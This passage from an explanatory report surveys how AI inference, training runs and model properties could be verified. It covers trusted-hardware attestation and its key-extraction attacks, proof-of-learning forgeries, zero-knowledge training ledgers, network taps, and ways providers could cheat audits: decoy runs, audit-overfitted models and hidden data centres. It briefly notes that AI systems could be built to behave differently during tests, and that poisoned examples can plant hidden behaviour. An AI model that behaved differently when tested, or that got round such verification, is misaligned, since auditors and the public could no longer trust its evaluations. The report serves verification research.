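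Each chip has its own signing key, and the manufacturer vouches for that key, so the verifier must start by trusting the manufacturer. Duddu and He explicitly assume that all parties trust the hardware maker, such as Intel or NVIDIA, and accept any attestation signed with its key.

Trusted execution environments are much closer to everyday use than cryptographic proofs. According to *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026), customers can rent servers with AMD's version from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and servers with Intel's version from Microsoft and Google. The performance loss is also modest. Song cites measurements on NVIDIA's H100 in which protection reduced output by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15.4% with a single one. However, Song notes that this protection isn't available on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

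### Physical attacks on the signing keys

In 2025, researchers disclosed several attacks, including TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that let a person with physical access to a server extract secrets from its protected memory. SecurityWeek reported that TEE.fail works against the latest systems from both Intel and AMD. NVIDIA's graphics processors rely on those systems, so the researchers could break the processors' attestation too. A forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, describes how the researchers forged an Intel attestation that contained nonsensical measurements but still passed verification at Intel's highest level of trust.

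Neither Intel nor AMD promised a fix. Intel (2025) said TEE.fail did not change its position that its product is not meant to prevent such physical attacks. The Hacker News (2025) reported that AMD took the same view and planned no countermeasures, and that there was no evidence of anyone using the attack in practice. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that a real fix requires hardware changes, and that well-guarded data centres are better protected because an attacker needs physical access to the machine.

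Guards at a data centre give a customer some protection against outsiders, but a customer who wants to know whether the provider swapped models needs protection against the provider. If the provider owns the data centre, the guards work for it. If it rents servers from a cloud company, the customer has to trust that company not to cooperate in an attack.

The provider could buy a separate server, extract the key from it, and use that key to sign false statements about a model running somewhere else. To rule this out, a verifier would have to know which chips are in the guarded building and accept attestations only from those.

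Some attacks do not require physical access. In May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* reported using only software to extract a root secret from AMD's third-generation server processors, which derive their attestation keys from that secret. An attestation from such a chip is poor evidence when the provider has full control of the machine.

Trusted hardware still makes cheating harder. A provider that could otherwise switch models by changing a setting has to carry out a deliberate attack, probably with the knowledge of several employees, and would struggle to pass it off as a mistake. That may be enough for many commercial customers, but it is less reassuring if the verifier is a rival state and the provider has a government's resources.

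### The closest match to a light client

| Method | What the verifier holds | Whom or what the verifier trusts | Suitable for secret weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve-Next (Song) | Model ID, prompt, answer, proof | The cryptography and the software | Yes |
| Random path (Anchuri and colleagues) | Commitment to the weights, prompt, answer, proof | The same, and that a cheat runs another model | No |
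| *TensorCommitments* | The weights | The cryptography and whoever ran the setup | No |
| *TOPLOC* | The weights, the full prompt, a graphics processor | Nobody else, if it reruns the model itself | Only through an auditor |
| Trusted hardware | The maker's public key, the expected hash | The chip maker and whoever controls the chips | Yes |

FlashProve-Next most resembles a light client. The verifier holds a short commitment, receives everything else from a party it doesn't trust, and checks it on an ordinary computer. The proof also covers whether the computation followed the rules, which a Tendermint light client leaves to the validators. A ZK rollup's proofs cover this too, but FlashProve-Next's proof covers only a sample of the work.

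The other methods also have blockchain counterparts. An auditor who checks fingerprints does the job of a full node, but faster. Trusted hardware works like an attestation client with a single signer. If someone steals the signing key, customers are in a similar position to KelpDAO's bridge, which accepted a valid signature on a transaction that never happened.

Even with a perfect proof, customers need to know that they have the same model ID as the auditors, so the ID would have to appear in a public log with independent witnesses. A valid proof also wouldn't rule out Hollow-LLM, an attack Song cites in which a provider commits to a large model but fills much of it with weights that require almost no computation. The provider's answers would still come from the committed weights, as the proof claims.

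All these methods prove that a certain computation took place, but none shows that the answer is true. Song explicitly excludes false information that a model picks up from outside tools, as well as backdoors already in the weights when the provider commits to them.

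## Can a training run be verified?

A proof that certain weights produced an answer does not show where those weights came from. Outsiders usually ask about a training run after it has ended, when the only traces are what the developer saved, mainly checkpoints and data. Researchers first tried to use these records as evidence of how the weights were produced.

### Early methods, 2021 to 2024

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021), by Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, introduced the first of these methods. The trainer saves checkpoints during the run and records which batches of data were used between them. A verifier picks some of the checkpoints, repeats the training from each one to the next, and measures how far its result is from the saved checkpoint. Rounding differences keep the two from matching exactly, so the verifier accepts any distance below a set tolerance.

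Someone who has a finished model but didn't train it can exploit this tolerance. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) describes an attack in which the attacker makes up a series of checkpoints that are closer together than the tolerance, then adjusts some training examples until they barely change the weights. Suppose the tolerance is 1 and the made-up checkpoints are 0.5 apart. When the verifier repeats a segment, the weights hardly move and end up about 0.5 from the next checkpoint, so the segment passes.

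*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) explains that proof-of-learning assumes each model has only one valid training record. If a trainer can make a second record with different data, both records pass verification, and the verifier can't confirm a claim about which examples the model learned from.

Choi and colleagues designed their 2023 method, proof-of-training-data, for claims of this kind. Their verifier also repeats a few segments, but it compares the error with the distance the weights travelled. If $W_{i-1}$ and $W_i$ are two saved checkpoints and $\hat W_i$ is the verifier's own result, a simplified version of the test is

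$$\frac{\lVert \hat W_i - W_i \rVert}{\lVert W_i - W_{i-1} \rVert} < \epsilon$$

In the attack above, the verifier's weights stay close to $W_{i-1}$, so the two distances are almost equal and their ratio is close to 1. An honest segment should give a much smaller ratio.

Repeating segments takes a lot of computation, so Choi and colleagues add less demanding tests that a verifier can run on every segment. Some check for odd jumps in the model's error or in the size of its weight changes. Another relies on the fact that a model briefly fits the examples it has just seen better than others, so each checkpoint should show traces of the latest batches. Such traces are good evidence that the trainer used the declared data, but Liu and Sharma (2026) point out in *Training Witnesses* that they don't rule out additional data. A developer that trained on everything it declared plus some leaked test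 questions could still pass.

### Searching for the first wrong step

In optimistic verifiable training, which Srivastava, Arora and Boneh proposed in 2024, an auditor repeats the whole run. The trainer logs how it rounded certain numbers, so the auditor can round them the same way and get identical checkpoints on a different type of chip. Each party builds a Merkle tree from its checkpoints, and they compare roots. The auditor accepts the run if the roots match. Otherwise, the two parties search for the first checkpoint that differs.

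Suppose the run has a million steps, with a checkpoint for each, and the trainer cheated at step 700,000. Every step builds on the one before, so the two parties' checkpoints agree up to step 699,999 and differ from then on. The parties first compare the hashes for the left half of the tree, which covers the first 524,288 steps. These match, so the first disagreement is in the right half. They keep halving the range, as a client can when two servers disagree about an answer. Since the tree has $2^{20}$ places, they reach a single step after 20 rounds. A judge then repeats only step 700,000, starting from the last checkpoint both parties accept, and sees who is wrong.

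On an optimistic rollup, the main blockchain settles disputes, and one honest person running a full node can check the whole rollup. To check a leading AI model's training run in the same way, an auditor would need all of the developer's data and a similar computing budget.

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the penalties of such systems but avoids the complete rerun. In its design, a company pays an outside provider to continue training an open model on the company's data. The provider puts down a deposit, trains the model, and posts commitments to its checkpoints on a blockchain. A random draw then selects which parts of the run a committee will repeat. If the provider's results differ too much from the committee's, the provider loses the deposit.

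The committee compares gradients, which show how each batch changes the weights, because dishonest training can be harder to spot in the weights. In Su and colleagues' tests, no attack succeeded against this check, while proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data each failed in at least one setting. The checks added 14.3% to the total computation. The provider saved a checkpoint every 2,000 steps instead of every step, which cut storage almost 2,000-fold.

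OVIG has validators and deposits, which AI models otherwise lack. But its committee needs to see the data and the weights, and most of the members have to be honest. This arrangement may suit a customer who supplied the data for an open model, but a company that keeps its model secret is unlikely to show it to a committee.

### A record of every step

Liu and Sharma's system records every training step and repeats a random 1% of them. Saving all the weights each time would be far too slow, so it uses a kind of fingerprint. A program on the trainer's computer multiplies each matrix of weights $W$ by a much smaller fixed matrix $Q$ and hashes the result:

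$$\text{fingerprint} = H(WQ)$$

A trainer can change the weights without changing $WQ$, but only by altering many of them at once, which makes the change easier to catch when the system repeats a step. Liu and Sharma also tried to train a small model to behave differently while keeping its fingerprint the same, but the fingerprint revealed every altered model they plotted.

If a verifier repeats 1% of steps, chosen at random, the chance of missing all $k$ dishonest steps is $0.99^k$. This is about 0.7% for 500 dishonest steps and 99% for one. On a model with 2 billion weights, recording and checking slowed training by at most 19% and increased memory use by at most 11%.

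The weak point is the recording program, which runs on the trainer's own computer. Liu and Sharma scramble its code and assume that the trainer can't imitate or modify it. They designed the system mainly so that researchers could trust each other's published results, and the assumption may be reasonable there. It is much harder to accept when the trainer is a large company that stands to gain billions of dollars by cheating.

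### Proofs about the finished model

Anyone who checks a training step by repeating it has to see the weights and the data. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this, but a training step takes more work to prove than a model's answer. The proof also has to cover backpropagation, in which the training software works backwards through the layers to find how each weight contributed to the error, and the weight updates that follow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that took 882 seconds to prove one step for an image model with 10 million weights. At that speed, proving a million steps would take 28 years.

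Proofs of individual steps are more practical when little of the model changes. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) treats adapters, small additions that developers train while the large model stays fixed, as the natural starting point. For this kind of training, *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes proofs that fail if the trainer uses an example outside the agreed data, skips or reorders updates, or changes the settings.

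Liang and colleagues leave out the training steps altogether. Their system, zkLLMPoT, proves how the finished model scores on a test:

1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as the model's error in predicting the next token, and a range of acceptable scores.
2. The trainer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor picks the texts for the test.
4. The trainer runs the model on these texts and proves that the committed weights give the score it reports.

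Because the auditor picks the texts after the trainer has committed, the trainer can't adapt the model to the test. The amount of computation required also doesn't depend on how long the training took. Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, on a text of 512 tokens. Checking a proof takes less than half a second. However, they calculated these times by adding up separate benchmarks of the main operations, run on made-up data, so a complete proof of a real model could take longer.

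zkLLMPoT proves a test result, although "PoT" stands for "proof of training". Someone who stole a competitor's weights could produce the same proof. An auditor can test a single text for a hint about the training data. An unusually low error suggests that the model has memorised the text, but this is far from proof that the text was in the data.

### A ledger for pre-training

A June 2026 proposal, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, comes much closer to a blockchain. In it, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang describe how a developer could publish a running record of its pre-training without revealing the contents, and prove randomly chosen parts on request. One intended use is to enforce rules such as the EU's AI Act, which singles out models trained with more than about $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations but relies on developers to report the number. Nobody has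 built the complete system yet.

Before training starts, the trainer publishes a commitment to three things:

$$h = H\big(H(\text{specification}),\ \text{root}(\text{dataset}),\ \text{root}(W_0)\big)$$

The specification completely describes one training step. It covers the model's architecture, the number formats, the order in which the chips add numbers, and the random seed that determines which examples go into which batch. Outsiders see only the specification's hash. $W_0$ stands for the initial weights.

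The auditor then picks random examples from the committed dataset. The trainer has to run one full step on them and prove that it followed the specification. This "genesis proof" connects the commitment to a real computation and is the first link in the record.

During every later step, the trainer's chips compute Merkle roots for six sets of numbers in each layer. If $C_t$ stands for the commitments from step $t$ and $n_t$ for a hash of the data that the servers exchanged during that step, the next link in the chain is

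$$a_t = H(a_{t-1},\ C_t,\ n_t,\ t)$$

As with Bitcoin's headers, each link fixes all the earlier ones.

The auditor also commits to a secret random number before the run. After the run, the auditor signs the last link and reveals the number, which determines the steps, layers and individual values to check. The trainer therefore can't know in advance which parts will be checked.

To answer a challenge, the trainer loads the weights from the selected step and repeats the computation. Suppose the model's first layer is on one server and its second layer on another, and the auditor's random number selects a unit in the first layer. The trainer supplies the unit's inputs, 2 and 3, its weights, 0.5 and 1, and its output, 4, with Merkle proofs that all of them match the record. The checking program confirms that

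$$2 \times 0.5 + 3 \times 1 = 4$$

The first server had to send this 4 to the second, so the program also checks that a 4 appears at the right place in the recorded network traffic. All of this happens inside a zero-knowledge proof, so the auditor learns only that the checks succeeded.

A trainer needs a lot of storage to be able to answer any challenge. One copy of a model with 405 billion weights takes up 810 gigabytes, so saving a copy at each of the last 100 steps takes 81 terabytes. To answer challenges about older steps, the trainer would have to keep far more copies, or save checkpoints less often and exactly repeat the steps in between.

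### How much cheating the ledger would catch

Within a selected step, the checks are very thorough. If 1% of the results in a large multiplication are wrong, the chance that 4,605 random samples miss all of them is

$$0.99^{4605} \approx 10^{-20}$$

The selection of steps is less reliable. If the auditor checks 1,000 steps and 1% of all steps are dishonest, the chance of missing every dishonest step is about 1 in 23,000. But if only one step in a run of 100,000 is dishonest, an auditor who checks 1,000 steps has a 1% chance of selecting it.

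A few dishonest training steps may be enough to do harm. Liu and Sharma cite research by Souly and colleagues, who found that an attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned examples to plant a hidden behaviour in a large model as in a small one. A trainer might fit these examples into a few steps, although later training could weaken their effect.

Honest trainers would sometimes fail a check too, because faulty hardware can silently corrupt numbers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would happen 100 to 1,000 times during a run of this size. A single error of this kind looks the same as deliberate tampering.

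It is much easier to check only how much computing the run used. Suppose a trainer secretly uses $\alpha$ times as much data as it declared. A share $1 - 1/\alpha$ of the steps then involves data outside the commitment, and the chance that $Q$ random checks miss all of these steps is

$$\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}\right)^{Q}$$

If the trainer doubled the data, seven checks would have a more than 99% chance of catching it. If the trainer added only 10%, the auditor would need 49 checks for the same probability. Extra training steps would produce more network traffic than the links in the chain account for. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that such an audit would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

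### The estimated cost

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) estimates that zero-knowledge proofs would add an overhead factor of about $5 \times 10^5$ to training, or roughly $50 trillion for a run that costs $100 million. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, who cite this figure, give their own estimate of 2% to 10% for the trainer's overhead, or $2 million to $10 million for the same run.

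The two estimates differ so much mainly because they apply to different kinds of system. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the older figure is for systems that prove a whole computation, in a form of arithmetic that AI chips don't use. In the new design, the chips work almost as usual, and the trainer proves only small samples of what they did.

Most of the 2% to 10% comes from making the chips add numbers in the same order every time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured this on eight processors training a model with 7 billion weights, where it slowed each step by 1.6% with short texts and 8.2% with long ones. Hashing would add an estimated 0.5% to 1.5%, and storage less than 0.1%. Large runs also split single layers across several chips. Existing methods of fixing the order of additions cut the connection speed for traffic between those chips by at least 64%, so these runs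 would need new software.

The proofs are a separate expense. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest the following mix for a run of 100,000 steps:

| What the trainer has to prove | Number of challenges | Cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 10,000 | $12 | $120,000 |
| One layer, in one direction | 500 | $60 | $30,000 |
| Six layers in a row | 100 | $360 | $36,000 |
| A complete step | 10 | $14,000 | $140,000 |

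This adds up to $326,000, or about 0.3% of the training budget. However, that covers full proofs of only ten steps, while the 1 in 23,000 figure above is based on 1,000 sampled steps. Fully proving 1,000 steps would raise the cost to about $14 million, more than the rest of the system put together.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a deployable prototype would take about 36 months, which would be mid-2029. The estimate depends on thirteen open problems, the riskiest of which is backpropagation. Nobody has yet made a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation for a language model in the floating-point arithmetic that chips use, even for a model with a million weights. If this problem had a fundamental obstacle, the protocol would need a redesign.

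The design also leaves out much of how companies train their leading models. It covers dense models, which use all their weights for every token, but not yet mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their parts. It excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own outputs, and runs spread over several data centres. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues believe they can add all of these without starting over. Until they do, a developer could prove its claims about pre-training but not about the later stages, which strongly affect how a model behaves.

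### The invented run

Without the network traffic, every hash in the record would come from the trainer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn that the trainer could then publish a consistent set of commitments for a computation that never took place on its cluster. Sampling could not detect this, because it only checks whether the record is internally consistent and follows the published rules.

A developer could also use a real run as a decoy. Suppose it trains a dangerous model on most of its chips and a small, harmless one on the rest, and publishes only the record of the harmless one. It could answer every challenge to that record honestly. If it later sold the dangerous model, customers could discover that the weights don't match the end of the published record, provided they had a proof of which model was answering them. They couldn't make this check if the developer used the model only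 internally.

Secrecy is less of a problem for blockchains than for AI training. An attacker can easily start a private chain in which every block follows the rules, but the chain is worthless as long as nobody else accepts its coins. A secret AI model, however, can be just as useful to its developer as a public one.

To rule out an invented run, somebody other than the trainer has to observe the machines. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose network taps, devices that copy the data passing through a cable. A large model doesn't fit on one server, so the servers constantly send each other activations and gradients during training. The auditor would tap the cables between them, and each tap would hash the traffic as it passed. Because the specification fixes the order of every addition, the same step always produces the same traffic. The trainer must therefore be able to reproduce traffic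 that matches the hashes, which it couldn't do with the record of a different run.

Developers who want to start sooner could have the servers' own network cards do the hashing and sign the results. The auditor would then have to trust the maker of the cards, as with other trusted hardware.

Taps have limits too, because they don't capture traffic between processors inside the same server. No stable standard specifies which bytes on a cable correspond to which numbers in the model, so auditors couldn't yet compare the two reliably. The taps provide independent evidence only if whoever controls them isn't working with the trainer.

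### Rerunning samples in a sealed room

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya also relies on taps, but proposes that computers rerun the samples instead of proving them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, published this working paper in 2026. The paper is about an agreement between rival states, such as the United States and China, that suspect each other of tampering with chips.

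In Cankaya's design, taps hash everything that enters or leaves a group of AI servers. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the owner of the servers keeps the data. The owner also recomputes the hashes to check that the taps aren't leaking anything else. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the owner feeds the matching data into a sealed-off room in the same data centre.

The room contains at least three small computer clusters, one trusted by the owner, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each cluster repeats the computation independently, and a result leaves the room only if all the clusters get the same result. This way, neither state has to trust the other's chips. If zero-knowledge proofs come to require much less computation, they could replace the room.

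If the owner can't supply data that match a hash, the owner fails the check. If the data match but the rerun gives a different result, the owner may have lied about the computation, or a machine may have malfunctioned. Cankaya argues that the two states would have to agree in advance on how to investigate such cases, because otherwise a cheater could blame every discrepancy on a malfunction.

The number of checks doesn't depend on the size of the data centre. If 3,000 random checks find nothing wrong, the verifier can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of the reported computations are false, since

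$$0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05$$

Cankaya wants to build the system from parts that already exist, so that states could install it within weeks or months, much faster than the 36 months that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect for their prototype. But the working paper is an early draft, several components still have to be built, and nobody has tested the full system against attackers.

The design also suits inference better than training. A few hundred chips can answer customers' prompts by themselves, and the taps on their outside connection mostly handle text. During training, chips throughout the cluster exchange far more data. The verifier would have to either treat the whole cluster as one sealed unit, or tap its fastest internal cables and probably record only random samples of the traffic.

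### Training that nobody declares

Baker and colleagues distinguish between checking that declared uses of AI chips were as described and checking that there were no undeclared uses. For the second task, verifiers have to account for what the chips in known data centres were doing and make sure that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large, scattered collection of chips.

In a known data centre, a verifier can compare the declared work with physical measurements. For example, if the declared training run would account for only 60% of the electricity the chips used, the verifier could ask what the rest was used for. Baker and colleagues warn that such methods still have unsolved technical problems.

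Cankaya suggests checking the servers' memory as well. The verifier fills it completely with random data, then requests random pieces and measures how quickly they come back. A server that kept part of a secret model in memory wouldn't have room for all the random data and would have to fetch some of it from elsewhere, which takes longer. Filling the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their disks would take hours. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has shown that a verifier can use such timing to reliably distinguish one server's memory from its neighbour's.

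None of this helps with a data centre that the verifiers don't know about. To find hidden sites, Baker and colleagues would rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies, supplemented by satellite images. States could begin using these methods with relatively little preparation, but it is unclear how well they would work. The success of a whistleblower programme, for instance, depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

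No method can prove that no undeclared training took place anywhere. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually become confident that nobody is breaking the rules on a large scale, by which they mean using thousands of chips for several months. They deliberately exclude smaller projects. A team that secretly retrained a finished model on a few dozen chips would therefore fall outside the system, even if the new version behaved very differently from the one auditors had examined.

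## What does a proven computation say about behaviour or inner states?

A blockchain's rules define what a recorded balance allows its owner to do. A proof about an AI model also yields a number, such as a test score or an activation, but no protocol defines what that number means. Proving that a model scored 99% on a test does not establish how it will do on questions it has not yet received, nor does proving an activation's value establish what the activation represented in the model's processing.

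### High scores on known questions

Cryptographers have designed schemes in which a company proves that its secret model meets a standard, such as accuracy or equal treatment of men and women. Typically, the company commits to the model, proves the model's score on an auditor's test cases, and later proves to customers that it still uses the same model.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model can pass such an audit and still perform terribly in use. In the paper's main example, an insurance company uses a model to decide claims and saves money whenever the model denies one. An auditor requires high accuracy to keep the company from denying valid claims. But if the company knows the audit cases before it commits to a model, it can produce one that does well on those cases and badly on most others.

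In one experiment, a model scored over 99% on the audit data but under 30% on new data drawn from the same distribution. The questions were yes-or-no, so random guessing would have scored about 50%. Luck and colleagues also built models that treated men and women almost identically on the audit data and about as differently as possible on other data.

The proofs were sound, since the committed models did get those scores. A further proof that the company followed the agreed training procedure would not have helped, because the company could still choose the data. Standard statistical comparisons of the training and audit data did not reliably expose the deception either.

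Luck and colleagues then examined nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three had no protection. The other three didn't specify when the company sees the audit data, but their designers suggested using public datasets, which would make the schemes vulnerable. Most of the experiments used decision trees, which sort cases through a series of simple questions. The results for neural networks are preliminary, so it is unclear how large the gap could be for a large language model.

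### Committing before the questions arrive

The fix is to make the audit data independent of both the model and its training data. As in Liang and colleagues' zkLLMPoT, the auditor draws test cases at random only after the company has committed to its model.

Luck and colleagues calculated how much such a test can establish. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most $t$ and passes any model whose error rate on $n$ random cases is at most $t + \delta$, where $\delta$ is a small margin. If a model's true error rate is above $t + 2\delta$, the chance that it passes anyway is at most

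$$2e^{-2n\delta^2}$$

With 10,000 cases and a margin of 2 percentage points, this is about 0.0007. An auditor who wants an error rate of at most 5% would therefore have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing a model that is wrong more than 9% of the time. Halving the margin requires four times as many cases.

The company usually sees the test cases during the audit, so the auditor can't safely reuse them. Luck and colleagues suggest regularly collecting fresh data, using further cryptography to hide the cases during the audit, or continuously checking the model on users' requests. They offer no similar fix for claims that don't involve a test set, such as differential privacy, which guarantees that a model reveals little about any individual in its training data. A proof of differential privacy depends on training data that the company selects.

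Even a fresh test measures only how often a model fails on cases like the auditor's. If a model fails on one request in a million, 10,000 random requests have only about a 1% chance of including a failure. The test cases may also differ from real use in a way that software can detect. In *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) warn that AI systems could be built to behave differently during tests, as cars did in the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015. Their auditing framework proves "well-defined computational statements", but auditors still have to decide whether those statements satisfy the law.

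### Measuring how fragile a model is

Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026), in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, take a different approach that doesn't need a test set. They look for signs in the model itself that it will do well on new data. One such sign is how much its error on the training data grows when somebody changes its weights slightly. If the error barely grows, the model is in a "flat" region, and models in flat regions tend to do better on new data. If it grows a lot, the region is "sharp". The usual measure of sharpness is

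$$\max_{\lVert \epsilon \rVert \leq \rho} \big( L(w + \epsilon) - L(w) \big)$$

where $L(w)$ is the error with weights $w$, and $\epsilon$ is any change no larger than $\rho$. Suppose a model has an error of 0.10. If the worst small change raises it to 0.11, the sharpness is 0.01. If the worst change raises it to 0.60, the sharpness is 0.50.

Measuring sharpness at a single point can mislead, because a model may be in a small flat spot surrounded by sharp regions. The average error can also look stable while the error on some examples grows sharply. Directional sharpness therefore makes a series of small changes to the model, each based on a random batch of training examples, and records the sharpness after each. These changes soon move a model out of a small flat spot, but a model in a wide flat region stays stable.

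In Tan and colleagues' experiments, this measure predicted performance on new data better than earlier measures of sharpness. It also flagged models that had planted backdoors or had fitted their training data too closely, when both test accuracy and ordinary sharpness missed the problem.

The proof also takes far less time than a proof of training. For VGG-11, an image-recognition network, proving the directional sharpness took 88.87 minutes. Tan and colleagues estimate that proving every step of its training would take 118,671 hours, or more than 13 years.

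Directional sharpness is only a statistical indicator, so a good value doesn't guarantee good behaviour. The proof also assumes that the training data is authentic. Tan and colleagues explicitly exclude companies that choose or forge this data to get a good result, the kind of cheating Luck and colleagues studied. An auditor worried about such cheating would need someone else to vouch for the data.

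### The same model with a different hash

A model's behaviour can at least be tested on new cases. Claims about its inner states are harder to check because the position and size of a number inside the model have no fixed meaning. These numbers can change while all the model's outputs stay the same.

Take a small network with two inputs, a middle layer of two units, and one output. Unit A has incoming weights 1 and 2 and an outgoing weight of 3. Unit B has incoming weights 4 and −1 and an outgoing weight of 5. For the inputs 2 and 1, the activations are

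$$A = 1 \times 2 + 2 \times 1 = 4, \qquad B = 4 \times 2 - 1 \times 1 = 7$$

and the output is $3 \times 4 + 5 \times 7 = 47$. Now list unit B first and unit A second, and move their weights with them. The output is $5 \times 7 + 3 \times 4$, which is still 47. But the file used to contain the weights 1, 2, 4, −1, 3, 5 and now contains 4, −1, 1, 2, 5, 3, so it has a completely different hash.

*The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) gives the general rule for a network with two layers of weights, $W_1$ and $W_2$. If $P$ is a matrix that reorders the units and $\sigma$ is the small extra step that each unit applies, then for every input $x$

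$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x) = (W_2 P^{\top})\,\sigma(P W_1 x)$$

The two sides describe the same function with different weights. On a real chip, the new order of additions might cause tiny rounding differences. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a layer of $M$ units has $M!$ possible orders. This is about 3.6 million for 10 units and a number with about 13,000 digits for 4,096 units.

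In many networks, the size of an activation is arbitrary too. If a unit's extra step only replaces negative numbers with zero, we can double its incoming weights and halve its outgoing weight. Unit A's activation then rises from 4 to 8, but it still contributes 12 to the output. Tan and colleagues note that rescaling can also make a model look flatter than it is, which led researchers to develop a measure of sharpness that rescaling doesn't affect. According to *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023), some networks of this type have symmetries other than reordering and rescaling.

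Relabelling the units changes the hash of the weights, the root of any Merkle tree built over them in file order, and the commitments to the units' activations, so two models with different hashes may behave identically. The meaning of an activation also depends on the file. A tool that reads the first unit gets 4 from the original network and 7 from the relabelled copy. But on a blockchain, swapping the entries for two accounts would change who owns the money.

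### How probes and sparse autoencoders work

The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. With activations 2, −1 and 3 and probe weights 0.5, 1 and 1, the score is $1 - 1 + 3 = 3$. To train a probe that detects false sentences, researchers run the model on many sentences they know to be true or false, then adjust the probe's weights until the scores separate the two groups. This method works only for properties the researchers thought of in advance and have labelled examples for.

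A sparse autoencoder is a small network that produces a list of properties from a model's activations without labelled examples. It splits the activations into parts, then reconstructs them from those parts. It is based on the theory that a model represents many more concepts than it has units, so a single unit responds to several unrelated concepts. The sparse autoencoder therefore has far more units, called features, than the layer it reads. It often has tens of thousands, but can use only a few at once.

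If $x$ is the list of activations, the encoder turns it into feature values $f(x)$, most of which are zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activations by adding up one fixed direction $d_i$ for each active feature:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $b$ is a constant. Training makes $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible while keeping few features active. The set of directions is called the dictionary. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each feature most and give it a label. For the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title", for example, one would hope to find features for tennis, each of the two players, England, and a decisive victory.

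If every model had a single correct list of features, the list could define what activations mean, as a protocol defines what account balances mean. Auditors could agree that feature 4,812 stands for "suspects a test", and a provider could prove the feature's value for a given prompt.

### Different tools find different features

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders find a canonical set of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and atomic (no feature splits into simpler ones). They trained autoencoders with 768 to 98,304 features on GPT-2, a small, old language model. Some features from the larger autoencoders added missing information when moved into smaller ones, so the smaller sets of features were incomplete.

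The larger dictionaries contained features that could be broken down further. Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of the first and found that a feature for Albert Einstein split into features such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Larger dictionaries tend to combine concepts because this lets them use fewer features at a time. With three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary might have six features and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger one can have nine features, one for each combination, and describe the square with just one. Leask and colleagues concluded that no single dictionary size suits every purpose.

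Even two sparse autoencoders of the same size can learn different features, because training starts from random numbers. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only those numbers between runs. With a dictionary of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, an open model, the runs shared only 30% of their features. A review of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), reports that the share is often below 50%, and that common features with clear meanings tend to be more stable than rare ones.

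Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement between runs with a smaller dictionary of 16,384 features. They trained 96 sparse autoencoders of this size on GPT-2, and a feature from one run reappeared in another about 75% of the time on average. Most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never. The stable features accounted for most of the reconstruction of the activations, while the unstable ones mostly responded to details such as word fragments or punctuation.

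Together, the unstable features still covered much the same region of the activations in every run, so they weren't simply noise. Each run divided that region differently, just as two maps of a town can have grid lines at different angles, so that a building has different coordinates on each.

Agreeing on one dictionary wouldn't remove all the ambiguity. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that two encoders can use the same dictionary, rebuild the activations equally well, and still report different features. As a simple illustration, take the directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (1, 1)$ and the activations $(2, 1)$. Then

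$$(2, 1) = 2d_1 + d_2 = d_1 + d_3$$

Both descriptions are exact and use two features. If $d_2$ had the label "suspects a test", one encoder's output would indicate suspicion and the other's wouldn't. A provider could prove either result, because each encoder would have computed its values correctly.

Nelson and colleagues also worked out conditions under which the readings become nearly unique. One condition is that concepts that occur together have sufficiently different directions. The team changed the design of the sparse autoencoder accordingly, which made it more stable and more accurate at rebuilding activations.

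### Many explanations for one small network

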